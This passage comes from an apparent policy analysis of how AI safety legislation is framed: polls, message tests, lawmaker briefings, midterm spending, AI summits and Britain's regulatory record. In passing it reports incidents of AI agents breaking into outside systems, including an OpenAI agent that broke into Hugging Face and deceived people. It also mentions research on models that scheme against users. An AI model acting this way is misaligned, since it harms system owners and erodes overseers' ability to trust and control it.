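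Jobs ranked first among the themes and children second. Existential risk came last overall, and last or second-to-last in most groups. Its highest rank was fourth, among 18- to 24-year-olds. Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations: people avoid thinking about their own death, underestimate the speed of exponential growth, and pay less attention to dangers unlike anything they have experienced.

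Best–worst choice only ranks messages against one another. It doesn't show that the top message would persuade people to act, or that the bottom one would put them off. No message in the test argued that safety helps innovation, so we don't know where that argument would have ranked. People in the focus groups cared a great deal about their jobs, the winning theme, but they rarely connected the threat to their jobs with politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

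A message about jobs or children may also build support for the wrong law. Someone worried about a child's attachment to a chatbot will want limits on chatbots, but may not care whether an auditor has examined a developer's plan for catastrophic risk. In *The UK AI Compass*, Stone (2026) warns that if children's safety becomes the only acceptable subject for AI regulation, companies can accept age checks and avoid all other rules.

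In July 2026, nine months after the Seismic test, an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face and engaged in deception. The incident seems to have made catastrophic risk easier to talk about. The damage was small compared with the disasters safety advocates fear, but the sequence of events was close to the one they had described.

*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of message testing by the research company Engagious with conservative and liberal men and women. In a dial test, people turn a dial up or down as they listen, so researchers can see which sentences win them over or lose them. The script for the first round, on 28 and 29 July, gave warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The August script described the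 Hugging Face break-in instead. Most participants had not heard of it, many were horrified, and dangers that had seemed far-fetched in July now seemed plausible.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds. Engagious does not report the number of participants, the dial scores or who paid for the work. It also made other changes to the script between rounds, including replacing the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanising, and adding an admission that the risks sounded like science fiction. The break-in probably made a difference, but it is impossible to say how much.

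The two studies' findings are more compatible than their headlines suggest. Engagious's script began with jobs, data centres and harm to children, which are close to the themes that did best in Seismic's test, before moving on to catastrophe. The break-in also gave people a concrete example of something they had never experienced. That fits Seismic's explanation about unfamiliar dangers better than its explanation about death, since a real example doesn't make a deadly outcome any more pleasant to think about.

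Engagious also tested an optimistic script that opposed safety rules. Participants did not believe its promises of longer lives, more food and a stronger economy, and were unimpressed by the idea of AI as an "infinitely patient tutor" for children. Advocates who argue that safety rules would unlock those benefits could meet the same disbelief, and people have no reason to support a law for benefits they don't expect. A more modest claim, such as that audits would help hospitals choose reliable software, might persuade more people.

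Participants in the first round supported six specific measures, including government tests, incident reports and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives liked the specific measures more than the general idea of regulation. If these results are typical, sponsors may win support by describing what a bill does, without having to convince people that AI will cause a disaster or an economic boom.

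### Business, billionaires and trust

In Britain, a pro-business message was less popular than a call to limit billionaires' power. Stone surveyed 2,911 adults there in December 2025, with philanthropic funding and data collected by the polling company YouGov. Stone asked them whether they would rather "rein in the unchecked power of billionaires" or support business and engineers to drive growth. About 64 percent chose the first option and 27 percent the second.

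The anti-billionaire option won by 90 percent to 6 among supporters of the left-wing Green Party, by 62 to 31 among Labour supporters and by 55 to 34 among supporters of Reform UK, a right-wing populist party. Only Conservatives were evenly divided. Stone concludes that advocates should present AI regulation as a way to rein in billionaire technology owners. That goes further than the evidence, because the question as he quotes it does not mention AI, and people may want to tax billionaires without having any view on audits of frontier models.

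The result fits what people think about AI itself. In the same survey, 68 percent expected AI to benefit mainly the wealthiest households and corporations. Americans seem to feel similarly, since 74 percent in the Quinnipiac poll did not trust the leaders of AI companies. Voters like these may hear "good for innovation" as "good for technology companies". But 80 percent of British voters also doubted their government's ability to control AI. An advocate who campaigns against billionaires also risks losing the backing of the companies whose support helped to pass the Illinois law.

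Stone's other questions suggest that opportunity becomes more attractive when the benefit is specific. On oversight, 78 percent wanted the government to be able to investigate, audit and halt risky systems, and only about 10 percent wanted to trust companies so that bureaucracy would not slow innovation. But opponents of sharing anonymised health records with companies led supporters by just seven points when the question gave new treatments and better care as the benefits. A national digital identity, presented as a way to simplify access to public services, also divided people fairly closely, 51 percent to 35 against. An exception was children's use of AI, which most people wanted to restrict even though the question mentioned learning and creativity.

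Stone also played five policy messages to people, who rated them continuously from 0 to 100. The best ones named who was responsible, what was at stake and what to do about it. Messages that offered hope without a plan did well while people listened, but they lost support when people thought about them, and they divided the parties. "Smart guardrails supercharge innovation" sounds a lot like one of these, though Stone did not test it.

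One hopeful argument did change opinion in a split test, where different people see different versions of a question. Stressing Britain's dependence on American technology raised support for developing AI in Britain by 10 points, while stressing competition from China raised it by only 2 and made opinion more divided. A message about national advantage can therefore change minds, but this one increased support for building AI, not for regulating it.

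### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have directly compared the message that safety helps innovation with the message that safety prevents harm. Most of the polls make people choose between safety and innovation, which assumes a conflict that supporters of pro-innovation messaging deny. The polls show that voters will support a safety measure without being told that it helps innovation, but not whether telling them would raise or lower that support.

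The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) shows how researchers could run the missing experiment. It reports three experiments on 7,867 American adults from July 2022 to March 2023. Researchers randomly assigned people to read either a short message for at least 30 seconds or nothing, then asked everyone the same questions about AI and policies to prevent harm from it. Any difference between the groups beyond chance must come from the message. But all the messages were about bias in AI systems, and the experiments predate most of today's frontier AI laws.

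A version for this debate would describe one bill, such as the FRONTIER Act, to three groups. One group would also read that the bill prevents disasters, another would read that it helps American companies innovate, and the third would get only the description. The experiment would need about 1,600 people per group to detect a difference of five percentage points reliably, so it would be smaller than the FrameWorks one. It should also include a version with a reply from opponents, because voters in a real campaign would hear them argue that the bill slows innovation. Besides asking whether people support the bill, it should ask how much the bill matters to them or invite them to write to their representative.

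Existing polls show a limit to how much public support a pro-innovation message could add. In the AI Policy Institute question that set safety review against AI opportunity, 69 percent chose safety and 19 percent chose opportunity. Suppose a pro-innovation message won over a third of the people who chose opportunity, but lost a tenth of those who chose safety because it sounded like a favour to technology companies. It would gain about 6 points and lose about 7. The third and the tenth are invented, but with so few people left to convert, even a small loss among existing supporters could cancel the gains.

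### Agreement, salience and votes

Large majorities favor safety, but not many people base their vote on AI yet. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters from May and June 2026. In that poll, 27 percent thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their top two issues. Twenty-five percent thought extinction was likely and did not put AI in their top two.

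About 2 percent both expected extinction and ranked AI highly. Roughly one in fourteen of the people who thought AI would probably kill everyone considered it a top issue, hardly more than among voters in general. Many of those who expected extinction may not have meant their answer literally, or may think that no politician can do anything about it. Either way, persuading more people that AI could be catastrophic may not be enough to make them vote on it.

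Trippenbach and colleagues draw on a survey in which about 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland also ranked AI below war, climate change, unemployment and other problems. They conclude that advocates should link AI to things people already worry about. In the institute's June survey, 74 percent of voters expected AI to become a more important political issue, but voters can expect that without caring more about AI themselves.

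Supporters of regulation may be more politically active than supporters of the AI industry. Stone divided the British public into six groups by their attitudes to AI. In the two groups most worried about AI and most in favour of regulation, more than half had signed a petition in the past year, while 45 percent of the group most favourable to the industry had taken no political action. He also found that people who had left the Labour Party were more worried about AI than those who had stayed. People who are unhappy with the government may be gloomier about most things, so this doesn't show that AI made them leave.

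If the 6 percent of American voters who put AI in their top two issues divide between safety review and AI opportunity in the same way as voters as a whole did, roughly 4 percent of the electorate would care a lot about AI and want safety, and roughly 1 percent would care a lot and want opportunity. A candidate for Congress who supported a safety bill against an opponent who rejected it could then gain up to 3 points, enough to decide a close race. But most of those voters already support a party, and the advantage disappears if both candidates say they favour guardrails.

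## Winning over lawmakers in both parties

A lawmaker who agrees with voters about guardrails still has to decide whether an AI bill is worth the trouble. Party leaders choose which bills get a vote, interest groups can fund campaigns against lawmakers who oppose them, and few legislators have staff with time to study AI. García Martínez reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that British members of Parliament usually have three to five staff, many of whom work mainly on constituents' problems.

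Lawmakers also watch other politicians. *Bottom Up?*, a study of more than 122 million Twitter messages from 2018 and 2021, examined who took an interest in an issue before state legislators did. According to PoliSciData's summary, the legislators responded reliably to debates in Congress and strongly to the public in their own states, but less to regional media. An advocate may therefore be able to get a state senator's attention by getting AI debated in Congress, even when few local voters care about it.

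### How an issue becomes partisan

Because a federal safety law will need votes from both parties in the Senate, its supporters have good reason to stop AI from becoming an issue on which members simply vote with their party. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, studied how state legislatures handled AI between 2019 and 2022, when neither party had a settled position. They identify four possible triggers of a partisan split:

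- How sponsors define the problem. Members of both parties worried about secrecy and privacy, but racial bias revived an old argument.
- Which policy tool they choose. Notices and consent forms divided the parties less than formal regulation did.
- Who takes part. Republicans gave companies' views much more weight than Democrats did, while both parties were willing to hear academics on specific questions.
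- Which established field of policy the bill falls into. A bill about police software can inherit the parties' quarrels over crime.

| Measure | Main subject of the debate | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019: public access to the workings of software that assesses defendants before trial | Racial bias at first, then transparency | Unanimous |
| Illinois, 2019: employers must get consent before AI reviews a video interview | Notice and privacy | Support from both parties |
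| Illinois, 2021: some employers that use AI in hiring must report applicants' race | Racial bias and the burden on business | Some Republicans opposed |
| Colorado, 2021: insurers must test their pricing systems and report the results | Discrimination | Party line |
| Colorado, 2022: limits on facial recognition by police and schools | Several risks, including bias | Support from some Republicans |

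The Idaho bill shows that a sponsor can win votes by redefining the problem, but may weaken the bill. Its Republican sponsor, Representative Chaney, and his allies first argued that the software could be racially biased. When opponents called this speculative, Chaney argued instead that nobody could see how much weight the software gave each fact about a defendant. He also dropped a requirement to show that the software was free of bias. The bill then passed unanimously, but it no longer required anyone to fix the harm its supporters had first raised.

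In a survey of 129 state legislators' offices in late 2021 and early 2022, Republicans and Democrats agreed more about the risks of AI than about how to address them. About 73 percent, including 76 percent of Democrats and 70 percent of Republicans, thought AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern that innovators should take more seriously. The rest thought the benefits for innovation were tremendous and the risks manageable. But 67 percent of Democrats wanted formal regulation, compared with 38 percent of Republicans, and Republicans were about 31 points less likely to support building up the government's own expertise in AI. Only about 2 percent of legislators replied, so these figures are rough.

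Jacobson and colleagues warn that early agreement may be a "pseudo-consensus". Republicans may accept a light rule because it heads off a heavier one, while Democrats accept it as a first step towards a heavier one. Both can vote to require a published safety plan, then split over a proposal that the government approve models before release.

By November 2026, AI safety had not yet split Congress along party lines, at least on average. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) scored every member's votes and statements from 1 (sceptical of AI) to 5 (strongly in favour). The parties' averages were close on safety, regulation, jobs and national security, and far apart only on data centres, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. Averages can hide disagreement over particular bills, but the gap suggests that advocates who tie frontier safety to the popular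 campaign against data centres could make safety a partisan issue too.

Arguing that AI safety strengthens the military carries a similar risk. In the survey of state legislators, 65 percent of Democrats thought the risks of autonomous weapons outweighed the benefits, compared with 29 percent of Republicans. A sponsor who presents AI safety as a way to field better weapons may please one party and worry the other. Loss of control over AI is easier to keep out of existing partisan disputes because neither party has a traditional position on it.

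### Emails to 7,300 legislative offices

Two of the same researchers had already tested which messages get legislators' attention. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices in late 2021. They randomly assigned each office one of six versions of the email. Some versions told a story, some offered expert information with a fact sheet, and some only described the think tank. Each version also stressed either technological competition or ethics. One story was about American rivalry with China, and another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition (Schiff and Schiff, 2024).

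The researchers counted how many offices clicked on a link, registered for a webinar or attended one. Expert information raised engagement by 28 percent over the plain description, and stories raised it by 34 percent, but the difference is too small to show that stories work better. Messages about ethics engaged legislators in both parties as much as messages about economic competition did.

These increases are relative, so if three in every hundred offices had responded to the plain email, a 34 percent rise would mean about four. A click also doesn't show that anyone changed their mind, and the ethical emails were not about catastrophe. Still, this is the closest thing to a direct comparison of appeals to lawmakers based on opportunity and on harm, and the opportunity emails did no better.

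Economic arguments can also appeal to a different party than an advocate expects. *Local economic data encourages legislators to open emails* (2022) reports an experiment in which researchers emailed 6,509 state legislators about childhood abuse and other early harms. Adding local economic data made Democrats more likely to open the email but had no such effect on Republicans.

### ControlAI's briefings

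ControlAI, a group that campaigns to prevent the development of superintelligence, has tried blunt safety-focused messaging on a large scale. Between late 2024 and mid-May 2025, García Martínez, one of its policy advisers, briefed more than 70 British lawmakers from several parties. Roughly a third were MPs, another third sat in the House of Lords, and the rest came from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Most knew little about AI beyond occasional use of a chatbot, and several said that technology companies often lobbied them about AI's benefits.

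A stranger from a campaign group who asserted that AI could cause human extinction would have had to prove it, so García Martínez opened with a 2023 statement that reducing this risk should be a global priority. Its signatories included Nobel laureates and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. García Martínez then explained that developers "grow" AI systems from data without fully understanding how they work, used research on models that scheme against their users, and compared AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, whose makers have to demonstrate safety first. The briefing ended with a request for public support.

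About one in three lawmakers agreed to sign ControlAI's statement, although people had warned the group that none would accept such strong wording. Andrea (2026), writing for ControlAI, later reported that about half of the British lawmakers it briefed went on to support the campaign, which had more than 110 supporters. By 5 May 2026 it had 125, after more than 160 meetings, according to an assessment co-written by lgonza, a member of the volunteer group Torchbearer Community. The increase in the rate may be due to better briefings, alarming news, or the reassurance of seeing a hundred colleagues' names on the list.

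The statement is less blunt than the briefings. It mentions extinction and says that superintelligence would compromise national and global security, but it also says that specialised AIs "boost growth, innovation, and public services". It asks the government to deliver on its promise of binding rules for the most powerful systems, which gave Labour members an extra reason to sign. The campaign shows that many politicians will sign a warning about extinction, but not whether they would have signed without the reassurance about growth.

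ControlAI also had no comparison group. Lawmakers who accept a 45-minute meeting about AI risk may be easier to persuade than those who decline, and some of them might have signed after a single email. The reported conversion rate of 48.5 percent excludes the people, probably a few dozen, who signed without a meeting or before their meeting began.

The political scientist Adam Zelizer described a better design in an interview with the Niskanen Center. While working for a caucus in a southern state legislature, he prepared briefings on 16 real bills and randomly chose four to present to each of about 75 legislators. He could then compare the positions of legislators who had been briefed on a bill with those of legislators who had not. ControlAI could do something similar by choosing at random which lawmakers to approach first. It could also test framing by arguing in half of its briefings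 that safety rules help British industry.

An assessment by lgonza compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. ControlAI gained supporters at a rate of about 94 a year, twice as fast as Zero Hour, which has campaigned for a climate and nature bill since 2020. But only about half of ControlAI's 93 supporters at Westminster were MPs, and it recruited MPs more slowly than the People's Pledge, which won over 87 in about a year to its call for a referendum on the EU. The People's Pledge, however, had a wealthy chairman and a cause that most voters already favoured. The assessment is only partly independent, because ControlAI staff helped found Torchbearer Community and commented on the draft.

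Signing a statement is much easier than voting for a law, because a signatory doesn't have to accept a particular text, defy party leaders or answer a local company that objects. The campaign has led to two debates in the House of Lords, and in March 2026 eleven MPs from three parties proposed an amendment that would let ministers order the shutdown of AI systems or data centres in an emergency. The Commons had not considered the amendment by early May. Ministers have far more influence over legislation than backbenchers. According to lgonza's assessment, ministers met the AI industry or its supporters at least 530 times from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and met ControlAI about once.

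### Methods of building two-party support

The most visible method in Congress is to find a co-sponsor from the other party before announcing a bill. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, have a Senate bill that would create a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems. In September 2026 they pressed congressional leaders for a vote on it, writing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). A joint bill is harder for either party to dismiss as the other side's project, and each sponsor can explain it to colleagues in familiar terms, but the sponsors can't make their leaders schedule a vote.

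Sponsors can also propose a specific measure rather than "more regulation". Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, have a bill that would require a "kill switch" that a person can operate. A conservative can support an off switch without wanting a larger government, which fits the reactions in Engagious's message tests. But some Republicans voted against the Illinois proposal on reporting applicants' race, even though it was specific and had no enforcement provisions.

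Another method is to give each ally a different reason to support the same measure. In Idaho, the trade body for bail insurers helped draft Chaney's bill because the risk software threatened its members' business. The American Civil Liberties Union told legislators about a lawsuit over Medicaid decisions the state had made with the help of algorithms. Chaney warned about unconstitutional practices hidden inside technology. They could all agree that the public should be able to inspect the software without agreeing about bail.

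An argument about opportunity can give some lawmakers a reason to support AI safety policy. Russell Fry, a South Carolina Republican, and the Democrat Suhas Subramanyam were founding an Innovators Caucus in September 2026 to bring small AI businesses into policymaking and start work on a federal framework. Small companies may want clear rules that their larger competitors can't write, while other supporters of the same framework care mainly about preventing disasters. Appealing to both groups works only if the final bill satisfies both. A sponsor who promises light regulation to businesses and strict audits to safety groups will disappoint one of them when the text appears.

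A coalition letter to Senate leaders, which ARI (2026) published on 16 September, put much less emphasis on opportunity. Twenty organisations signed it, including the conservative Institute for Family Studies, the progressive Demand Progress Action, Consumer Reports and several AI safety groups. They asked for mandatory standards set by the government, mandatory independent evaluations, and a federal floor instead of full preemption. They cited that summer's AI incidents, whistleblowers' accounts and companies' broken promises. They mentioned innovation only to say that American laboratories lead the world in it but "cannot be trusted" to write the rules for public safety.

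The signatories kept their list of demands short. They said that protections for whistleblowers and for children who use chatbots deserved attention, but did not make their support conditional on these protections. This let groups with different priorities endorse one text. The letter is good evidence that left and right can cooperate on AI without a promise of growth. However, most of the signatories were already campaigning for stronger rules, and none was a senator.

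### The industry's money in the midterms

AI companies and their investors were meanwhile trying to influence who would sit in the next Congress, mainly through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

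The industry funded two opposing networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among its largest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards. Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave it $1 million, and the company gave millions more to an associated nonprofit on condition that it not spend the money on elections, according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026).

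The two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries. By Sledge's count, they spent $21.3 million of this supporting or opposing Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act who was running for a House seat. Stan gives slightly higher figures, with more than $8.1 million from Leading the Future against Bores and about $15 million from Public First for him. Leading the Future helped defeat Bores, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

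Many of the advertisements run by groups with AI money never mentioned AI (Texas Tribune, 2026). *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) describes an exception, a Kansas advertisement that promoted AI and warned that politicians such as Bernie Sanders would regulate it for their own benefit. The groups that avoided the subject probably doubted that it would win votes. Leading the Future told Fox News, however, that it supported "pro-innovation candidates" who understood the need for a national framework. Lawmakers who hear an audit bill described as pro-innovation will have heard the same phrase from a group that has spent millions to keep regulation light.

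Sledge found that by late October, only 5 percent of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Leading the Future spent most of its general-election money on safe seats, where a win proves little. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Public First had mixed results. A Republican incumbent it opposed in Colorado lost, but a Republican it had backed in an Alabama primary then lost the general election.

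White found that the side backed by AI and cryptocurrency money had lost nine of the first twelve competitive races to be called. This is weak evidence about AI alone, because cryptocurrency groups had spent more than $64 million on the Ohio Senate race. Newsweek counted 13 strong supporters of AI among 15 House Republicans who lost, but nobody can tell whether those views lost them votes without knowing how many Republican winners held similar views. Republicans were losing across the country that night, and the main AI issue in the campaign was data centres, as Chow (2026) describes in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*.

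The results suggest that industry money couldn't rescue candidates in a bad year. They are much weaker evidence that voters rewarded support for frontier safety. The results may still change how lawmakers behave. A member who had opposed a safety bill for fear of a campaign like the one against Bores now has less reason to worry, especially since Leading the Future finished the election with just over $20 million, down from around $100 million. Sam Altman of OpenAI had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

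### What moved Congress in autumn 2026

Bipartisan work on AI increased suddenly in September 2026, and the timing suggests that events drove the increase more than a new message did. Solender reported that several efforts had appeared in the week since current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly warned that their companies' products could threaten human existence. Hawley and Blumenthal wrote that incidents in which groups of AI agents hacked into public systems had "removed lingering doubts" about the danger. The next day, ARI's coalition gave both the employees' warnings and the hacking incidents as reasons.

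These explanations are no more conclusive than Didech's were in Illinois, but the alternatives fit the timing worse. Sponsors had been calling safety bills good for innovation for years, and that message did not change noticeably in September. Company leaders' warnings were not new either, since the heads of the largest laboratories had signed the statement about extinction in 2023. The break-in at Hugging Face and similar incidents gave those warnings concrete examples, and employees who could speak from inside the companies made them harder to dismiss as marketing.

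The whistleblowers also had a message, which focused on safety. Their effect supports ControlAI's view that lawmakers respond to alarming claims from people in a position to know. It doesn't show that an ordinary advocate could achieve the same result with the same words.

Earlier advocacy still mattered because it had produced bills for worried members to support. The FRONTIER Act was already before the House, and Lieu and Moran had their kill switch proposal. Without them, members might have spent the autumn arguing about where to begin. Solender notes that Congress now cooperates most often in response to crises, and cites the 2021 and 2022 laws on infrastructure, semiconductors and guns. Sponsors had also been working on some of those subjects for years.

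The alarm did not lead to a vote. Speaker Mike Johnson indicated that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess that lasted until after the election, and said Congress should "not smother American innovation". Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax, and asked when the leaders of any industry had ever sought rules that could bankrupt them. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act had promised all summer that their bill would protect innovation, but this does not seem to have reassured either man.

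Lieu had privately proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI if Democrats won the House, which they now have. Such a committee could keep members of both parties working on these bills after the summer's incidents are no longer in the news.

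## Governments that put opportunity first: the AI summits, Britain and the EU

The United States has not passed a federal AI safety law, so the longest records of opportunity-focused messaging come from other countries. Britain officially adopted a "pro-innovation" approach to AI in March 2023. The EU passed a binding AI law, then loosened parts of it to help its companies compete. Over the same period, governments held four international AI summits, and safety gradually stopped being the main subject.

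### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

| Summit | Governments behind the main declaration | Main promise on safety | How governments presented opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Joint study of the risks from frontier models | Benefits that safe AI would bring |
| AI Seoul Summit, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Companies to set risk limits and stop if they could not stay within them | Innovation and inclusion as goals alongside safety |
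| AI Action Summit, Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries | General principles | Investment, wide access, sustainability |
| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, February 2026 | Nearly 90 countries and international organisations | Voluntary cooperation | Development and economic growth |

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) begins with AI's "enormous global opportunities", although the summit at Bletchley Park was about safety. In it, governments accepted that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but they also recommended a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation. China and the United States both agreed to the text, which set no limit on what any company could build.

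Companies made the strongest promise six months later in Seoul. Sixteen developers from the United States, China, the Middle East and Europe agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, according to the British government's announcement, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Each framework would state the level at which a risk became intolerable. The law firm Freshfields explains that the companies also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. They chose their own limits, and nobody could punish them for breaking the promise. Still, the commitment was fairly demanding, and the summit leaders' call for "safe, innovative and inclusive AI" did not prevent it.

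Governments in Seoul also said they would develop proposals on severe risks in time for the Paris summit, but that summit produced no agreed limits. Its declaration listed safety among seven qualities, calling for AI that was "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy", as Davies (2025) reported for Euronews. eTrade for all saw this as the end of the "Bletchley AI safety narrative", though it noted that the text gave more weight to more immediate problems such as jobs, consumer protection and concentrated markets. *World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation* reports that France and the EU turned from strict rules towards investment at the summit. The American vice president, JD Vance, told the summit, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety," in a speech that the blogger thezvi quotes in *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*.

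The United States, Britain and China were among the signatories of the New Delhi declaration, which was voluntary and concentrated on spreading AI's benefits to more people and countries. Leading companies promised to share anonymised data on how people use their systems and to test models in more languages. Better tests in Hindi or Swahili may well reveal faults that English tests miss, but the promises did not require developers to hold back models that failed them.

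### Whether opportunity brought in more countries

The number of signatories roughly tripled between Bletchley Park and New Delhi, partly because France and India invited many more governments than Britain had. Opportunity-focused messaging can therefore explain only some of the increase.

The drop from 29 signatories at Bletchley Park to 11 at Seoul, as counted in CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, is also a misleading measure of interest. 28 countries and the EU took part in the Seoul summit, according to the Australian Government, but only a smaller group of leaders signed the declaration. That group, which did not include China, had exactly the same members as the one that *Safety Testing* (2023) lists as having discussed testing with AI companies at Bletchley Park.

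The Paris summit is the best evidence that a less safety-focused text can attract more countries. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) counted 58 signatory countries at the close, including China and India, but the United States and Britain did not sign. CSIS reports that the Americans disliked the text's emphasis on multilateral cooperation and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Britain's spokesperson complained that it did not "sufficiently address harder questions around national security". Britain may also have wanted to avoid a split with Washington, but if its stated reason was sincere, the weak treatment of security kept it from signing. Governments also meant different things by "opportunity". France stressed sharing AI widely, while Vance wanted fewer rules for the companies building it.

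Commitments weakened after Seoul, but the messaging was only one of several changes. Donald Trump had returned to office three weeks before the Paris summit. A text that sixty governments can accept will also usually contain weaker commitments than one that only eleven have to accept. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* concluded that the meeting had exposed deep divisions, and recommended narrower cooperation on security risks, which would probably mean fewer signatories.

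### The Paris Call

President Emmanuel Macron of France tried something close to this on 9 November 2026. After a summer in which AI agents had broken into outside systems, he gathered about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, most of them by video, to agree on the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six signatory countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The declaration stayed open to other signatories. A copy published the next day, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omits Japan's Sakana AI, leaving nine companies.

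The signatories described the dangers much more specifically than governments had in Paris the year before, naming loss of control and misaligned models as risks. Developers promised to build ways of shutting a model down, even during training or internal use, and governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. The parties also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their safety tests.

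The declaration's qualifications weaken these commitments considerably. Developers will support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". On incidents, the parties recognised the value of sharing information and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". They set no deadlines or common risk limits. The companies did not repeat their Seoul promise to stop if they could not control a risk, although the text mentions the Seoul commitments as groundwork. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and that the French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth.

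Returning to safety language therefore did not make the commitments as strong as Seoul's, and far fewer governments signed than in New Delhi. But the Paris Call's signatories also called reliable AI an "unprecedented" driver of progress and presented their work as a foundation for "safe adoption", so the Call wasn't a pure test of safety-focused messaging.

### What Britain built

In March 2023 Britain's Conservative government published a white paper (a formal statement of policy) called *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. Ministers argued that hasty legislation could stifle useful products, and that proportionate rules would build public trust and so encourage people to use AI. They asked existing regulators to apply five principles within their own fields, rather than creating a new regulator or passing a new law. The principles were safety, transparency, fairness, accountability,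 and a way for people to challenge harmful decisions. Ministers expected to give regulators a legal duty to consider these principles later, but had not done so when they left office in July 2024.

The British government gave £100 million to a taskforce on advanced AI, which became the AI Safety Institute at the time of the Bletchley summit. The institute tests frontier models, often before release, with the developers' permission. In February 2025, days after the Paris summit, the Labour government renamed it the AI Security Institute and directed it to focus on crime and national security rather than bias or free speech. Four months later, the US government removed "safety" from its own institute's name.

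The British institute kept producing useful findings after the change. In May 2026 it reported that the length of the hacking tasks frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, cited this result when he updated Parliament on that summer's incidents in *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026). He presented safety as a condition of growth, saying that seizing the opportunity of AI "requires confidence in and understanding of the technology itself".

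Ministers have also promoted safety as an industry. AI assurance is the business of testing AI systems and certifying that they meet a standard. In November 2024 the government estimated that 524 firms in Britain supplied it, adding about £1 billion a year to the economy, and that this contribution could grow to more than £6.5 billion by 2035. Only 84 of those firms specialised in AI assurance, so much of the £1 billion comes from consultancies and others that also do different work. The £6.5 billion is a forecast for an industry whose customers may have little reason to buy until a law or an insurer requires it. It also includes auditors' earnings, which are a cost to the companies that hire them, so spending on audits adds to the economy as a whole only if it prevents harm, improves products or brings in foreign customers.

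The House of Commons committee on business thinks Britain could become a global leader in exporting AI assurance. The title of its November 2026 report, *Guardrails for growth*, combines both kinds of messaging (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026). The committee also cites estimates that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years, and argues that this won't happen if people don't trust AI. But the estimates are of AI's effect on productivity, and don't show how much of that growth depends on safety rules.

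### What Britain did not legislate

The same committee found ten gaps in Britain's framework. The government has no legal right to inspect a frontier model and no power to stop its release. Developers don't have to report serious incidents or allow independent checks of their safety claims. The AI Security Institute depends on developers' cooperation, and the committee pointed out that this doesn't guarantee they will act when the institute's assessment differs from their own.

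Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. The King's Speech that July, which set out the new government's planned laws, referred to such a law, but ministers then repeatedly postponed the bill. By October 2026 they wanted Britain to lead the world on AI safety but could not agree on how far the rules should go or which risks they should cover, according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026).

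Ministers did start to look for a faster route, and on 12 October the government said it would consider using a cybersecurity bill already before Parliament to deal with AI incidents, including near misses and loss of control. "We will legislate wherever necessary," Narayan said in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Smith (2026) reports in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that within days ministers had proposed a clause that would give them broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. If Parliament passes it, Britain could gain a strong power over AI developers without passing an AI bill. The clause was presented as a cybersecurity measure after a summer of hacking incidents, which suggests that arguments about threats persuaded ministers to seek this power when three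 years of pro-innovation language had not.

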